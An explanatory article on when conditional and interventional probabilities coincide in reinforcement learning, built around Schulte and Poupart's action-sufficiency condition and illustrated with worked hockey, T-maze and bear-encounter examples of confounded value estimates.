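# When conditional and causal probabilities coincide in online reinforcement learning, and why the distinction matters for agent models

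## Observing an action versus intervening on it

The conditional probability of an outcome given an action is how likely the outcome is among cases where the action occurred. The interventional, or causal, probability is how likely the outcome is if someone sets the action, regardless of what would otherwise have caused it. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent improves its behaviour by learning which actions bring reward. To choose between actions, the agent needs the interventional probability, but the usual algorithms estimate the conditional one from records of which outcomes followed which actions. This substitution does no harm when the two probabilities agree, but sometimes they are far apart.

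In a stock example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, people who visit the doctor are more likely to be ill, but sending someone to the doctor does not make them ill. In an invented town of 1,000 people, 100 are ill. In a given week, 50 of them see a doctor, and 45 of the 900 healthy people go for check-ups, so P(ill | visit) = 50/95, or about 0.53. If all 1,000 people were sent to the doctor, 100 of the visitors would be ill, so P(ill | do(visit)) = P(ill) = 0.10, where "do" marks an action that someone has imposed.

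Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, spells out what happens to a decision maker who confuses the two. A rational agent picks the option x with the highest expected utility,

EU(x) = Σ_y P_x(y) U(y),

where U(y) is the value of outcome y and P_x(y) is the probability that y would follow if the agent did x. Put the conditional probability P(y | x) in place of P_x(y), and patients stay away from doctors to lower their chance of serious illness, while people tamper with barometers to prevent storms. Pearl adds a subtler case: doctors would recommend a drug to men and to women, but not to a patient whose sex they did not know. This can happen if women take the drug more often than men and also recover less often for unrelated reasons. The drug helps within each sex, but the people who take it are mostly women, and as a group they recover less often than the people who do not.

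### Causal graphs and the truncation rule

A causal graph is a drawing of which variables act directly on which. Each variable is a node, an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect, and no path of arrows leads back to where it started. The direct causes of a variable are its parents. If each variable depends only on its parents and on noise of its own, the joint distribution of all the variables splits into one factor per variable:

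P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | pa₁) × … × P(vₙ | paₙ),

where paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of the i-th variable. The doctor example has the graph illness → visit, and its joint distribution is P(illness) × P(visit | illness).

Probability theory also allows the other order, P(visit) × P(illness | visit), which gives the same joint distribution. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) single out the causal order because it is the only one in which each factor corresponds to a mechanism in the world, and they expect a change to one mechanism to leave the others unchanged. Their example is altitude and temperature at weather stations. Austria and Switzerland have different distributions of altitude, but altitude affects temperature in much the same way in both, so P(temperature | altitude) carries over from one country to the other but P(altitude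 | temperature) does not.

An intervention is a local change of this kind. To compute the effect of do(A=a) one applies the truncation rule, which Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, take over from Pearl:

1. Delete every arrow into A.
2. Give A the value a with probability 1.
3. Keep every other factor as it was.

The new joint distribution is the old product without the factor for A, and it gives probability zero to any case in which A has a value other than a. If we also have evidence O about the situation, we condition on it after removing the arrows into A, so P(Y | O, do(A=a)) is the probability of Y given O in the truncated graph. In the town example, deleting the arrow from illness to visit doesn't change P(illness), so P(illness | do(visit)) is 0.10.

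The result depends on drawing the arrows correctly. If the arrow had been drawn from visit to illness, the rule would have deleted nothing and returned 0.53. Passive observation generally can't show which graph is right. For example, Schölkopf and colleagues note that storks predict human birth rates in Europe reasonably well. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might drive both, and all three graphs fit the same observed distributions of the two variables. The Causal Hierarchy Theorem in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2021) shows more generally that data about associations almost always leave the effects of interventions undetermined. Determining those effects requires other information, such as the order of events or who chose the actions and on what basis, and both are unusually accessible in reinforcement learning.

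### How a confounder separates the two probabilities

A confounder is a common cause of the action and the outcome that one does not condition on. Schulte and Poupart's running example, from hockey or soccer, reduces to the smallest graph with a confounder when the player is close to the goal. Its three nodes are the player's health (H), a shot (A) and a goal (Y). Health affects both the decision to shoot (H → A) and the chance of scoring (H → Y), and the shot also affects the chance of scoring (A → Y). Half of the players are healthy, and a player shoots exactly when healthy. A healthy player's shot goes in half the time, because the goalkeeper is out of form half the time. An injured player's shot would never go in.

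The two probabilities of a goal after a shot are

P(y | a) = Σ_h P(h | a) P(y | h, a)

P(y | do(a)) = Σ_h P(h) P(y | h, a).

The conditional and interventional probabilities differ only in the weights on health. An observer who sees a shot can infer that the player is healthy, so P(H=1 | A=1) = 1 and the conditional probability of a goal is 1/2. A coach who orders a shot learns nothing about the player's health, so the chance that the player is healthy stays at 1/2 and the interventional probability is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/4.

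In slides for a talk on *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning*, Schulte and Poupart illustrate the numbers with a hockey example. The Edmonton Oilers shoot from close range only when they are healthy, and they score on 50% of those shots. The coach of the Vancouver Canucks sees how often they score but can't see their health. He tells his own players to shoot whenever they get close, they score 25% of the time, and he wrongly concludes that they are worse players.

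The two probabilities differ only if both arrows leaving health are present. If injured players shot as accurately as healthy ones, the arrow from health to goal would disappear and both probabilities would be 1/2. If a coin toss decided when to shoot, the arrow from health to shot would disappear, P(h | a) would equal P(h), and both formulas would give 1/4. Medical trials randomise treatment for this reason. Observing health and conditioning on it also removes the difference, because a shot by a player known to be healthy has a 1/2 chance of going in whether the player chose it or the coach ordered it.

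### What the order of events rules out

An action and a reward can be associated because the action affects the reward, because the reward affects the action, or because something else affects both (confounding). Reinforcement learning data are time-stamped, and the reward for an action arrives after the action, so it cannot have affected the action. The main remaining concern is confounding. According to Schulte and Poupart, a conditional probability that predicts later events from earlier ones is causal unless the evidence omits a common cause.

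Time stamps also change the doctor example. In the original version, illness (the outcome) causes the visit (the action). If we instead ask whether a visit on Monday makes illness on Tuesday more likely, Monday's illness is a cause of both the visit and Tuesday's illness. The problem is now confounding rather than reverse causation, and comparing people who were equally ill on Monday would remove it.

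The protection fails if the time steps are too long. A driver's own brake light comes on because the driver brakes, but a dataset with long time steps may record both in the same step. The light then looks like part of the situation in which the driver decided to brake, so conditioning on that situation means conditioning on an effect of the action. Schulte and Poupart assume that such cases do not occur, which simplifies their formal arguments, and add that their main conclusions do not depend on this assumption.

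A rule that covers only the common causes of the action and the reward needs a small correction, because earlier events can mislead even when no common cause is missing. Suppose one hidden variable influences the action, a second influences the reward, and both influence something the observer conditions on. Given that observation, the action is evidence about the first hidden variable, therefore about the second, and therefore about the reward, although neither variable causes both the action and the reward. A rule that covers every cause of the action also handles this case.

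### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

At each step, the agent takes an action in the current state and receives a numerical reward, and the environment moves to a new state. If the probabilities of the reward and next state depend only on the current state and action, the set-up is a Markov decision process. A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which assigns each state an action or a probability for each action. The action value Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on (usually with later rewards discounted). An agent with accurate action values can improve its policy by switching to the action with the highest value in each state. Action values depend on the reward probability P(r | s, a) and the transition probability P(s′ | s, a), which are both written as conditional probabilities.

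An agent often sees only part of the state, which is called partial observability. Both players in Go see the whole state, but a hockey player does not know how well the opposing goalkeeper feels. An agent's observation signal consists of the variables it receives and can base its decisions on. Two agents in the same environment can have different observation signals, as when an athlete knows she is injured but her coach in the stands does not.

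The behaviour policy is the rule that chose the actions in the data. The learned policy is the rule that someone wants to evaluate or improve from those data. Two distinctions follow, and newcomers tend to run them together. In online learning the agent gathers its data by acting, whereas in offline learning it works from a fixed record, often of another agent's actions. On-policy learning evaluates the same policy that produced the data, and off-policy learning evaluates a different one. All four combinations occur:

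| | On-policy | Off-policy |
|---|---|---|
| Online | A player judges her present habit by its results | A player tries a random move now and then, but evaluates the habit without the random moves |
| Offline | An analyst rates a team's habit from records of that team's matches | A coach uses another team's records to evaluate a new rule for his own |

Usage varies. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) contrasts online learning with off-policy learning, meaning learning from offline data that a different policy or agent generated.

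### The dispute over conditional probabilities

Causal inference and reinforcement learning both study the effects of actions, but according to Bareinboim and colleagues they developed with virtually no interaction. Treatments and responses in causal inference correspond to actions and rewards in reinforcement learning. Students of causal inference learn early to distinguish P(Y | A=a) from P(Y | do(A=a)), whereas students of reinforcement learning use P(s′ | s, a) to choose actions from the start and get good results in many settings.

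The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that agents should favour variables that causally influence rewards or transitions, rather than treat all observed correlations as equally informative. But after Pearl dismissed most of machine learning as curve fitting in an interview, the blog post *ML beyond Curve Fitting* (2018) called this an overstatement that conveniently ignores reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learner acts and observes the result, which is close to running an experiment.

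Schölkopf and colleagues briefly conceded that reinforcement learning sometimes does estimate do-probabilities directly. For example, they wrote, "on-policy learning estimates do-probabilities for the interventions specified by the policy". This concession covers only the interventions that the policy makes. Elsewhere in the review, they interpreted action values as the probability of a return given the agent's state and do(action), and said this is why one can estimate them from data. They also warned that if an agent has a partial model and does not observe the environment at every step, the environment may act as an unobserved confounder of its actions and rewards.

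The remark came without a proof. Schulte and Poupart quote it in their slides and ask whether anyone can formalise and prove it, and whether it holds only for on-policy learning. They attempt this in their 2024 paper, where they argue that the equality holds when the learner observes all the direct causes of the actions in its data. They claim that online learning meets this condition, whether or not it is on-policy. The published version, *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?* (Schulte and Poupart, 2025), no longer has the claim about online learning in its title. In its abstract, the key factor is instead whether the learning agent could itself execute the behaviour policy, given what it can observe.

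## Action-sufficient observation sets

If you know everything that led an agent to act, you learn nothing more about its situation from seeing the action. Schulte and Poupart formalize this idea by calling a set of observed variables action-sufficient if it contains all the parents of the action in the causal graph.

In a structural causal model, which Schulte and Poupart use for counterfactuals, each variable is a deterministic function of its parents, so randomness has to enter through an unobserved parent. A policy of shooting 70% of the time, for example, needs something like a hidden roll of a die. Requiring every direct cause of the action to be observed would therefore exclude any agent that acts partly at random. So for these models, Schulte and Poupart allow the action to have a hidden parent, which they call a noise variable, as long as that parent has no other children. An action-sufficient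 observation set is then a set of observed variables that contains every direct cause of the action except noise variables.

This definition does not refer to the causes of the outcome. Whether a set meets it depends on who acted, since a different behaviour policy can give the action different parents. Schulte and Poupart show that, if the graph has no redundant arrows into the action, a set is action-sufficient exactly when someone who observes that set could execute the behaviour policy. The 2025 version can therefore state its condition in terms of what the learner could execute.

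### Why the two probabilities coincide

The central lemma is that if O is action-sufficient, then P(Y | O, A=a) = P(Y | O, do(A=a)) for any outcomes Y. Schulte and Poupart note that this lemma follows from Pearl's do-calculus, a set of rules for rewriting expressions that contain "do", and also prove it directly from the truncation rule.

The truncation rule deletes one factor from the joint distribution and keeps the others. So if v is any assignment of values to the variables other than the action,

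P(v, a) = P(a | pa) × P(v | do(a)),

where pa stands for the values that v gives to the parents of the action. Now split v into the observations o, the outcome y and everything else, u. The conditional probability is a ratio of two sums:

P(y | o, a) = Σ_u P(a | pa) P(u, y, o | do(a)) / Σ_{u,y′} P(a | pa) P(u, y′, o | do(a)).

Because O contains all the action's parents, fixing o also fixes pa. P(a | pa) is therefore the same in every term of both sums and cancels, leaving P(y, o | do(a)) / P(o | do(a)), which equals P(y | o, do(a)). If the action also has a noise parent, we average over the noise to get P(a | pa), which still cancels because nothing else depends on the noise.

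The learner only needs O to contain the parents. It does not need to know the graph or the agent's action probabilities.

The same algebra shows what happens if a parent is missing from O. The factor P(a | pa) then varies from term to term and acts as a weight. Write w for this factor, which is the agent's probability of taking action a in given circumstances, and write 1_y for a variable that equals 1 if y happens and 0 otherwise. Rearranging the ratio gives

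P(y | o, a) − P(y | o, do(a)) = Cov(1_y, w) / E(w),

with the covariance and the mean both taken in the truncated graph, given o. The gap is positive if the agent is more likely to act in circumstances where the action would succeed. Competent agents usually behave like this, so an expert's record tends to overstate how well her actions would work for someone who copied them without knowing what she knew.

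### The hockey example in full

The complete version of the hockey example has five yes-or-no variables. The player's health, the player's closeness to the goal and the goalkeeper's health are independent, and each has probability 1/2. The player shoots exactly when healthy and close to the goal. The player scores exactly when he shoots, is healthy, is close, and faces an unfit goalkeeper. (One displayed formula in the 2024 paper omits the player's health from the scoring rule. The surrounding text, the structural equation and the computed probabilities all include it.)

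When the player is close to the goal, there are four equally likely cases:

| Player | Goalkeeper | Player decides | Someone orders a shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Unfit | Shoots and scores | Scores |
| Healthy | Fit | Shoots and fails | Fails |
| Injured | Unfit | Does not shoot | Fails |
| Injured | Fit | Does not shoot | Fails |

A healthy athlete observes both parents of the shot, her health and her location, so only the first two rows are possible for her. A shot scores in one of those two rows, so the probability of a goal is 1/2 whether she chose the shot or someone ordered it. A coach who sees only the location has to consider all four rows. As in the smaller graph, the probability is 1/2 for shots that players chose to take, because one of the two scores, and 1/4 for shots that he orders, because one of the four scores. In the covariance formula, w is 1 for healthy players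 and 0 for injured ones, so the covariance is 1/8, the mean is 1/2, and the gap is 1/4.

Neither the athlete nor the coach can see the goalkeeper's health. It affects the result as much as the athlete's health does, but it does not affect the decision to shoot, so leaving it out causes no bias. If the athlete could see it, she could predict the result of her shot with certainty, but 1/2 is the correct probability for someone who can't.

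We can extend the comparison by hiding the location as well. Suppose that whichever variables the observer sees have the value "yes":

| Observed | P(goal \| observed, shot) | P(goal \| observed, do(shot)) |
|---|---|---|
| Health and closeness | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Closeness only | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Health only | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Neither | 1/2 | 1/8 |

The conditional probability is always 1/2, because even an observer who saw neither the player's health nor location can infer from a shot that the player is healthy and close. The interventional probability falls as the observer knows less, and each value is correct for an observer with that much information. Someone who orders a shot without knowing the player's health or location has a 1/8 chance of seeing a goal, but couldn't tell from the conditional estimates that 1/2 is wrong.

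### Overlap and untried actions

The proof divides by P(a | pa), so the lemma requires the action to have nonzero probability in every situation where we want to evaluate it. Schulte and Poupart do not state this condition, which is known as overlap or positivity. Without it, the conditional probability is 0/0 and therefore undefined, although the truncated graph may still give a well-defined interventional probability.

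The hockey player's rule violates overlap. An injured player near the goal never shoots, so P(goal | close, injured, shot) is undefined, whereas P(goal | close, injured, do(shot)) is 0. A healthy player near the goal always shoots, so probabilities conditional on her passing are also undefined.

Every deterministic policy has this problem, because it takes only one action in each situation. An action-sufficient set ensures that the estimate for that action is causal. But to improve the policy, the learner has to compare the action with alternatives, and the data contain no conditional probabilities for those. A program may still produce numbers for them, such as the initial values in a table of action values or a neural network's extrapolations from other situations, but the lemma doesn't justify these numbers.

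A missing parent can also hide a lack of overlap. All the shots taken close to the goal came from healthy players, so the data contain no evidence about such shots by injured players, and collecting more data under the same rule would not produce any. The coach does not observe injuries. He sees players close to the goal shoot half the time, so the data appear to him to cover both shooting and not shooting.

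### Random actions

Reinforcement learning agents often explore by taking random actions some of the time. Suppose that a player close to the goal follows the usual rule with probability 1 − e, and with probability e tosses a fair coin to decide whether to shoot. Healthy players now shoot with probability 1 − e/2 and injured players with probability e/2. As the two groups are equally large, healthy players take a fraction 1 − e/2 of the shots, and they score on half of them. For an observer who does not know the player's health, then,

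P(goal | close, shot) = (1 − e/2)/2.

| e | Estimate without health | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.475 | 0.225 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |

The correct value is 0.25 throughout. The error is (1 − e)/4, so making a tenth of the decisions random removes only a tenth of the error. A small amount of exploration therefore removes little of the error when the learner does not observe a cause of the actions.

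If the learner sees the player's health, the same exploration gives it the correct success rate of shooting for both healthy and injured players. Over 4,000 occasions close to the goal, with e = 0.1 and every frequency equal to its expected value, the 2,000 healthy players take 1,900 shots and score 950 goals, while the 2,000 injured players take 100 shots and score none. The success rates are therefore 1/2 and 0. The second rate can be estimated because the data now include shots by injured players, which the deterministic rule never produced. Pooling the two groups gives 950 goals from 2,000 shots, or 0.475.

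A coach who can't see health could still get the right answer if he knew which decisions came from the coin. These 400 decisions are a small randomised trial inside the ordinary data. They lead to 200 shots, half of them by healthy players, and 50 goals, so the success rate is 50/200, or 1/4.

In a fully randomised trial, e = 1, so the coin is the only cause of the action, and it affects nothing else. Even the empty set is then action-sufficient, so the experimenter need not observe, or even think of, the variables that would otherwise confound the comparison.

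This holds only if the coin decides the action and the odds are the same for everyone. If a medical trial gives older patients a higher chance of treatment, age is a parent of the treatment and the analyst must condition on it. If patients can refuse the drug, the causes of refusal also affect who takes it. The coin still identifies the effect of being offered the drug, but comparing patients who took it with those who didn't may give a confounded estimate.

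### Hidden causes that do no harm

Action sufficiency guarantees the equality, but it can also hold without action sufficiency. In the variant of the hockey example where the player's health affects the decision to shoot but not the chance of scoring, both probabilities are 1/2 even for a coach who cannot see health.

In this variant, health affects only the shot, so Schulte and Poupart count it as noise and allow it to stay hidden. Now suppose an injury also causes a limp that has no effect on scoring. Health then has two children and no longer counts as noise, so the coach's observation set is not action-sufficient, even though both probabilities are still 1/2.

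A wider test, Pearl's back-door criterion, covers this case. A back-door path is a chain of arrows, pointing in any direction, that connects the action to the outcome and starts with an arrow into the action. A set of variables meets the criterion if it contains no effects of the action and blocks every back-door path. There are two ways for a path to be blocked:

- The set contains a variable in the middle of a chain (i → m → j) or a fork (i ← m → j) on the path.
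- The path contains a collider (i → m ← j), and the set contains neither m nor any effect of m.

If the observations meet this criterion and overlap holds, the conditional and interventional probabilities agree.

The action's parents always meet the criterion. Every back-door path first goes from the action to one of its parents. That parent has an arrow pointing to the action, so it can't be a collider on the path, and conditioning on it blocks the path. Noise parents can remain hidden because no path continues beyond them.

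Other sets block the back-door paths closer to the outcome. Suppose health affects scoring only through skating speed, which cameras record. The back-door path is then shot ← health → speed → goal, and a coach can block it by conditioning on speed, without observing health. He has to know how health affects goals to use this approach, whereas action sufficiency requires knowing how players decide to shoot. In reinforcement learning, the decision process is often easier to know, because someone wrote the program that makes the decisions, while the environment may be largely unknown.

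Action-sufficient sets also remain valid when more observations from before the action are added, whereas other sets that meet the back-door criterion can fail. Suppose a player shoots exactly when he feels bold, and a shot scores exactly when the goalkeeper is unfit. Boldness and the goalkeeper's fitness are independent, each with probability 1/2, and the coach observes neither. The conditional and causal probabilities of a goal after a shot are both 1/2.

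Before play starts, a commentator who knows both facts predicts an exciting game if the player is bold or the goalkeeper is unfit. If the coach looks only at games with this prediction, three equally likely cases remain:

- The player is bold and the goalkeeper is unfit.
- The player is bold and the goalkeeper is fit.
- The player is not bold and the goalkeeper is unfit.

A shot that the coach orders scores in two of the three cases, so the interventional probability is 2/3. But the player chooses to shoot only in the two cases where he is bold, and he scores in one of them, so the conditional probability is 1/2. The prediction is a collider, and conditioning on it links boldness to the goalkeeper's fitness. This is why the definition requires that noise affect nothing else, not just that it have no effect on the reward. If the coach could also observe boldness, the set would be action-sufficient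 and both probabilities for a bold player would again be 1/2.

The back-door criterion also justifies computing an interventional probability by averaging over variables in the set that are unavailable when the agent decides. The earlier calculation, for example, averaged over health to get 1/4.

Schulte and Poupart do this calculation but question how useful it is to an offline learner, who by assumption has no access to the hidden variable. They suggest that the athlete, who does know her health, could work out the average and pass it on to the coach.

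Even the athlete would face the overlap problem, because the average includes the success rate of injured players who shoot, and under the original rule injured players never shoot. Schulte and Poupart can supply that rate because they wrote the scoring equation. With 10% exploration, the athlete could instead estimate it from the 100 shots by injured players. Bareinboim and colleagues also develop a graphical criterion for off-policy learning when hidden confounding remains possible.

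### Why effects of the action should stay out of the set

The proof of the lemma works for any set that contains the action's parents, even if the set also contains some of the action's effects. In that case the conditional and causal probabilities are still equal, but they are no longer the ones a decision maker needs.

Suppose a drug prevents strokes only by lowering blood pressure. With the drug, 80% of patients have normal blood pressure a month later, compared with 40% without it. The risk of a stroke is 10% at normal pressure and 30% at high pressure, so the drug reduces the overall risk from 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.22 to 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.14. But if the doctor conditions on blood pressure a month later, patients with the same reading have the same risk whether or not they took the drug. The conditional and interventional probabilities then agree, but both make the drug look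 useless. Next month's blood pressure is still unknown when the doctor decides whether to prescribe the drug, and the treatment is meant to change it.

A dataset can condition on an effect without anyone intending it. If a coach studies only highlight reels, which include a play because it ended in a goal, he has conditioned on the result. Even if the reels showed every detail of the players' health and location, he would still overestimate how often shots go in.

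When a learner chooses an action, the observation set should contain the action's causes and may contain other things known beforehand, but it should exclude anything the action affects. Schulte and Poupart add this exclusion explicitly when they extend the lemma to what-if counterfactuals. In their one-step models, the reward is the action's only effect within the same step, so the exclusion means only that the learner must not condition on the reward it is trying to predict.

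### A different notion with the same name

*Action-Sufficient State Representation Learning for Control with Structural Constraints* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses "action-sufficient" in another sense. It studies which features of the underlying state an agent needs to choose well when its observations are complicated, such as images. For example, a pedestrian deciding when to cross a road can rely on the colour of the traffic light, a single binary variable, and ignore most of what he sees.

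The action-sufficient representation is defined recursively. It includes every state variable that directly affects the next reward, or that affects the next value of a variable already included. Under standard assumptions connecting the graph to the statistical dependencies in the data, these variables are provably the smallest subset of the state that is sufficient for learning a policy.

Huang and colleagues therefore look for causes of the reward, whereas Schulte and Poupart look for causes of the action:

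| | Schulte and Poupart | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimating the effects of actions without confounding | Choosing good actions from a compact state |
| What the set must contain | Direct causes of the action, apart from noise | State variables that affect present or future reward |
| Set in the hockey example | Player's health and closeness | Player's health, closeness and goalkeeper's health |
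| Set if the player shoots at random | Empty | Unchanged |

The last row differs because Huang and colleagues' environment model does not depend on the behaviour policy. In a footnote, Schulte and Poupart acknowledge the clash and suggest "causal action sufficiency" as a clearer name for their own condition.

An agent can satisfy the causal condition and still leave out information that would help it choose. Schulte and Poupart point out that a learner need not condition on everything it observes, because conditioning on the parents of the action is enough to prevent confounding. They treat a further variable as irrelevant to the decision if, given the action and its parents, it does not help predict the reward or the next state. The goalkeeper's health is relevant by this definition. If a healthy player near the goal could see it but had always ignored it, she could correctly estimate, without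 conditioning on it, that her shots go in half the time. But she would not learn that they always go in when the goalkeeper is unfit and never when he is fit.

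## Sequences of decisions: memory, beliefs and action values

So far the hockey player has made one decision, based on what she could see at that moment. An agent that acts repeatedly can also use what it saw earlier. If it does, its memory is one of the causes of its actions, so an action-sufficient set has to include that memory.

### Why memory belongs in the conditioning set

The goalkeeper's fitness caused no bias in the one-step example because it did not affect the decision to shoot. It can affect that decision when the player remembers earlier play. Suppose an unfit goalkeeper fumbles an early, easy ball half the time and a fit one never does, and a healthy player close to the goal shoots only if she remembers a fumble. She then shoots only at unfit goalkeepers, so every shot goes in. If someone who did not see the early play orders her to shoot, the shot goes in half the time.

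The player's health and location at the moment of each shot were action-sufficient before, but an analyst who records only these now gets 1 instead of 1/2. The goalkeeper's fitness has become a confounder through the path shot ← memory ← fumble ← fitness → goal. Conditioning on whether there was a fumble blocks this path.

The agent's whole history of observations and actions may matter, and it grows at every step. Agents usually compress this history into a belief state, a probability distribution over the parts of the environment that they cannot see. The player starts with a belief of 1/2 that the goalkeeper is unfit. This belief rises to 1 if he fumbles the ball and falls to 1/3 if he handles it cleanly.

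Write o for what the agent observes, z for the hidden part of the state and b(z) for the belief. After action a and a new observation o′, Schulte and Poupart update the belief by

b′(z′) = α P(o′ | z′, o, a) Σ_z P(z′ | z, o, a) b(z).

The sum carries the old belief forward through the environment's dynamics. The factor in front of it gives more weight to hidden states that made the new observation likely, and α rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1.

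The formula includes only the action's effects and does not treat the agent's choice of a as evidence about what z was when it chose. The agent can leave out this evidence if its choice depended only on things already reflected in its belief. A coach watching a player shoot cannot leave it out, because the player's choice to shoot is evidence about her health.

### Executable policies

Schulte and Poupart call a policy executable with a given observation signal if, at every time t,

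π(a_t | z_t, o_≤t, a_<t) = π(a_t | o_≤t, a_<t),

where o_≤t is everything observed so far and a_<t is every earlier action. Once we know the history, the hidden state does not help to predict the action. Shooting when healthy and close is executable for the athlete but not for the coach. A policy based on beliefs is also executable, since the agent computes its beliefs from its history.

As mentioned in the previous section, executability and action sufficiency are equivalent if the graph has no redundant arrows into the action. To prove this, first suppose the agent's observations and belief include all the action's parents. Given those parents, the action is independent of everything it does not affect, including the hidden state, so the policy is executable. Conversely, suppose the policy is executable but the action has a hidden parent. By the minimality assumption, each parent helps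 predict the action whatever else one already knows, so the hidden parent would too, which contradicts executability.

Minimality is a strong assumption. If every injured player wears a bandage and no healthy player does, a coach who sees bandages but not health can execute the athlete's rule, even though health is a parent of the shot. Minimality excludes this case because health has no predictive value once the bandage is known. The conditional and causal probabilities are still equal. By the covariance formula, they differ only if the action's probability varies with hidden circumstances, and it doesn't for an observer who could execute the policy.

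### When action values agree

An action value depends on later rewards as well as the next one, so the one-step result has to hold for both transitions and rewards. Schulte and Poupart's Proposition 1 states that if the observation signal is action-sufficient, the conditional and interventional probabilities are equal for both the reward and the next state. The displayed equations condition only on the current observations, but the proof also conditions on the agent's belief. The fumble example shows that conditioning on the belief is necessary when the agent has a memory.

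Proposition 2 extends the result to action values. The interventional values satisfy a version of the Bellman equation, which splits the value of an action into the reward now and the value of what comes next:

Q(⟨o, b⟩, do(a)) = R(⟨o, b⟩, do(a)) + γ Σ_o′ P(o′ | ⟨o, b⟩, do(a)) V(⟨o′, b′⟩)

V(⟨o, b⟩) = Σ_a π(a | ⟨o, b⟩) Q(⟨o, b⟩, do(a)).

Here ⟨o, b⟩ is the pair of current observation and current belief, R is the expected reward and γ is the discount factor for later rewards. The ordinary equation has a in place of do(a). By Proposition 1, this replacement changes neither the rewards nor the transition probabilities, so both equations have the same solution. In a task with a last step, we can see this by working backwards. At the last step, the action value is the expected reward, which is the same in both equations. Each earlier action value depends only on expected rewards, transition probabilities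 and later action values, so it is also the same in both.

The result holds for every policy that uses the same observation signal, including those that did not produce the data. But the learner now needs overlap at every step, because if an action late in a sequence was never tried, the data cannot support value estimates for the earlier steps that lead to it.

### A coach who orders a shot half the time

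Schulte and Poupart work through a case where the values differ, adding three rules to the hockey example. A shot always ends the attack. If the player near the goal does not shoot, her team keeps the ball near the goal with probability 1/2 and otherwise loses it permanently. The health of the player and the goalkeeper stays the same.

The coach copies the players' overall shooting rate and evaluates the rule "near the goal, shoot with probability 1/2", which he could execute himself. If he uses the conditional probability of scoring, 1/2, the value V of being near the goal satisfies

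V = 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 × V, so V = 1/3.

The first term is the chance of ordering a shot times the chance that it scores. The second is the chance of not ordering one, times the chance of keeping the ball, times the value of being in the same position again. With the interventional probability of scoring, 1/4, the recursion becomes

V = 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 × V, so V = 1/6.

We can check the second answer directly. Under this rule an attack ends in a shot with probability 2/3, and an ordered shot scores with probability 1/4, which gives 1/6.

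Both recursions keep the belief about the player's health at 1/2 after she does not shoot. This is correct in the second, because an order not to shoot gives no information about her health, but inconsistent in the first. The conditional probability of 1/2 is based on taking a shot as proof that the player is healthy, so a decision not to shoot should prove that she is injured, and an injured player never scores. With that update, the second term is zero and the value is 1/4, which is how often the players score when they follow their own rule. The naive 1/3 is therefore higher than both the value of the coach's rule and the value of the policy that produced his data.

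The error would not change the coach's decision in this example. Ordering a shot every time has a conditional value of 1/2 and an interventional value of 1/4, and it beats the half-time rule on either calculation. A confounded estimate does harm when it makes the worse of two options look better, as it would if the coach had an alternative play worth 0.3.

### Forgetting the cue in a T-maze

The coach was learning from other people's decisions. An agent can make the same mistake with its own data if its estimates don't condition on all the information it used to choose its actions.

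In a T-maze, a corridor leads to a junction where the agent turns left or right. At the start, a cue shows which side holds a reward of 1, and each side is equally likely. The junction always looks the same. The agent remembers the cue and turns to the side it showed, so it always gets the reward.

Suppose the agent estimates action values only from what it sees at the junction. Every turn in its records, left or right, earned a reward, so both estimates are 1. But P(reward | junction, do(left)) is 1/2, because a left turn imposed without regard to the cue is correct half the time. The omitted cue is a confounder. As with the hockey shots, a little exploration hardly helps. If the agent tosses a coin for a tenth of its turns, both estimates fall only to 0.95.

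The junction-only estimates correctly predict that an agent that keeps following the cue will get a reward of 1 from the junction onwards. But they are equal for both turns, so an agent that chose its turn by comparing them would turn arbitrarily and get 1/2 on average. If the agent includes the cue, or its memory of the cue, the estimates differ. After a left cue, turning left is worth 1 and turning right, which exploration lets the agent try, is worth 0.

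### Models that predict from a list of actions

The same omission can occur in a learned model that an agent uses for planning. Such a model may have to predict camera images, which takes a lot of computation and is often unnecessary if the agent only needs the reward. Many planners therefore use partial models, which leave out some or all of the intermediate observations. At the extreme, the model predicts the reward at the end from only a start state and a list of actions. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) showed that the omitted observations can confound these models.

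In their main example, an agent can visit a forest, where it meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. It sees which bear it has met, then hugs the bear or runs away. Hugging the teddy gives a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5, and running away gives 0. The plan "visit the forest, then hug" has an expected reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25.

Now train a partial model on the experience of an agent that nearly always hugs teddies and runs from grizzlies. In these data a hug almost always follows a meeting with a teddy, so the model predicts a reward close to 1. Write s₀ for the start, s₁ for the bear, a₀ and a₁ for the two actions and r for the reward. The model learns

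P(r | s₀, a₀, a₁) = Σ_s₁ P(s₁ | s₀, a₀, a₁) P(r | s₁, a₁),

whereas the interventional probability is

P(r | s₀, do(a₀), do(a₁)) = Σ_s₁ P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) P(r | s₁, a₁).

In the first formula the later action is evidence about which bear the agent met.

Rezende and colleagues then let the agent stay at home for a reward of 0.6. Staying at home is the best choice because even an agent that reacts perfectly to the bear averages only 0.5 in the forest. A planner that uses the partial model estimates an average reward of nearly 1 in the forest, so it goes there.

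The error grows with the skill of the agent that supplied the data. If that agent chooses correctly with probability p for each bear, a fraction p of its hugs go to teddies, and the model predicts p − 0.5(1 − p) = 1.5p − 0.5 for visiting and hugging. At p = 1/2 this gives the correct value, 0.25. Once p exceeds about 0.73, the prediction is above 0.6 and the planner leaves home.

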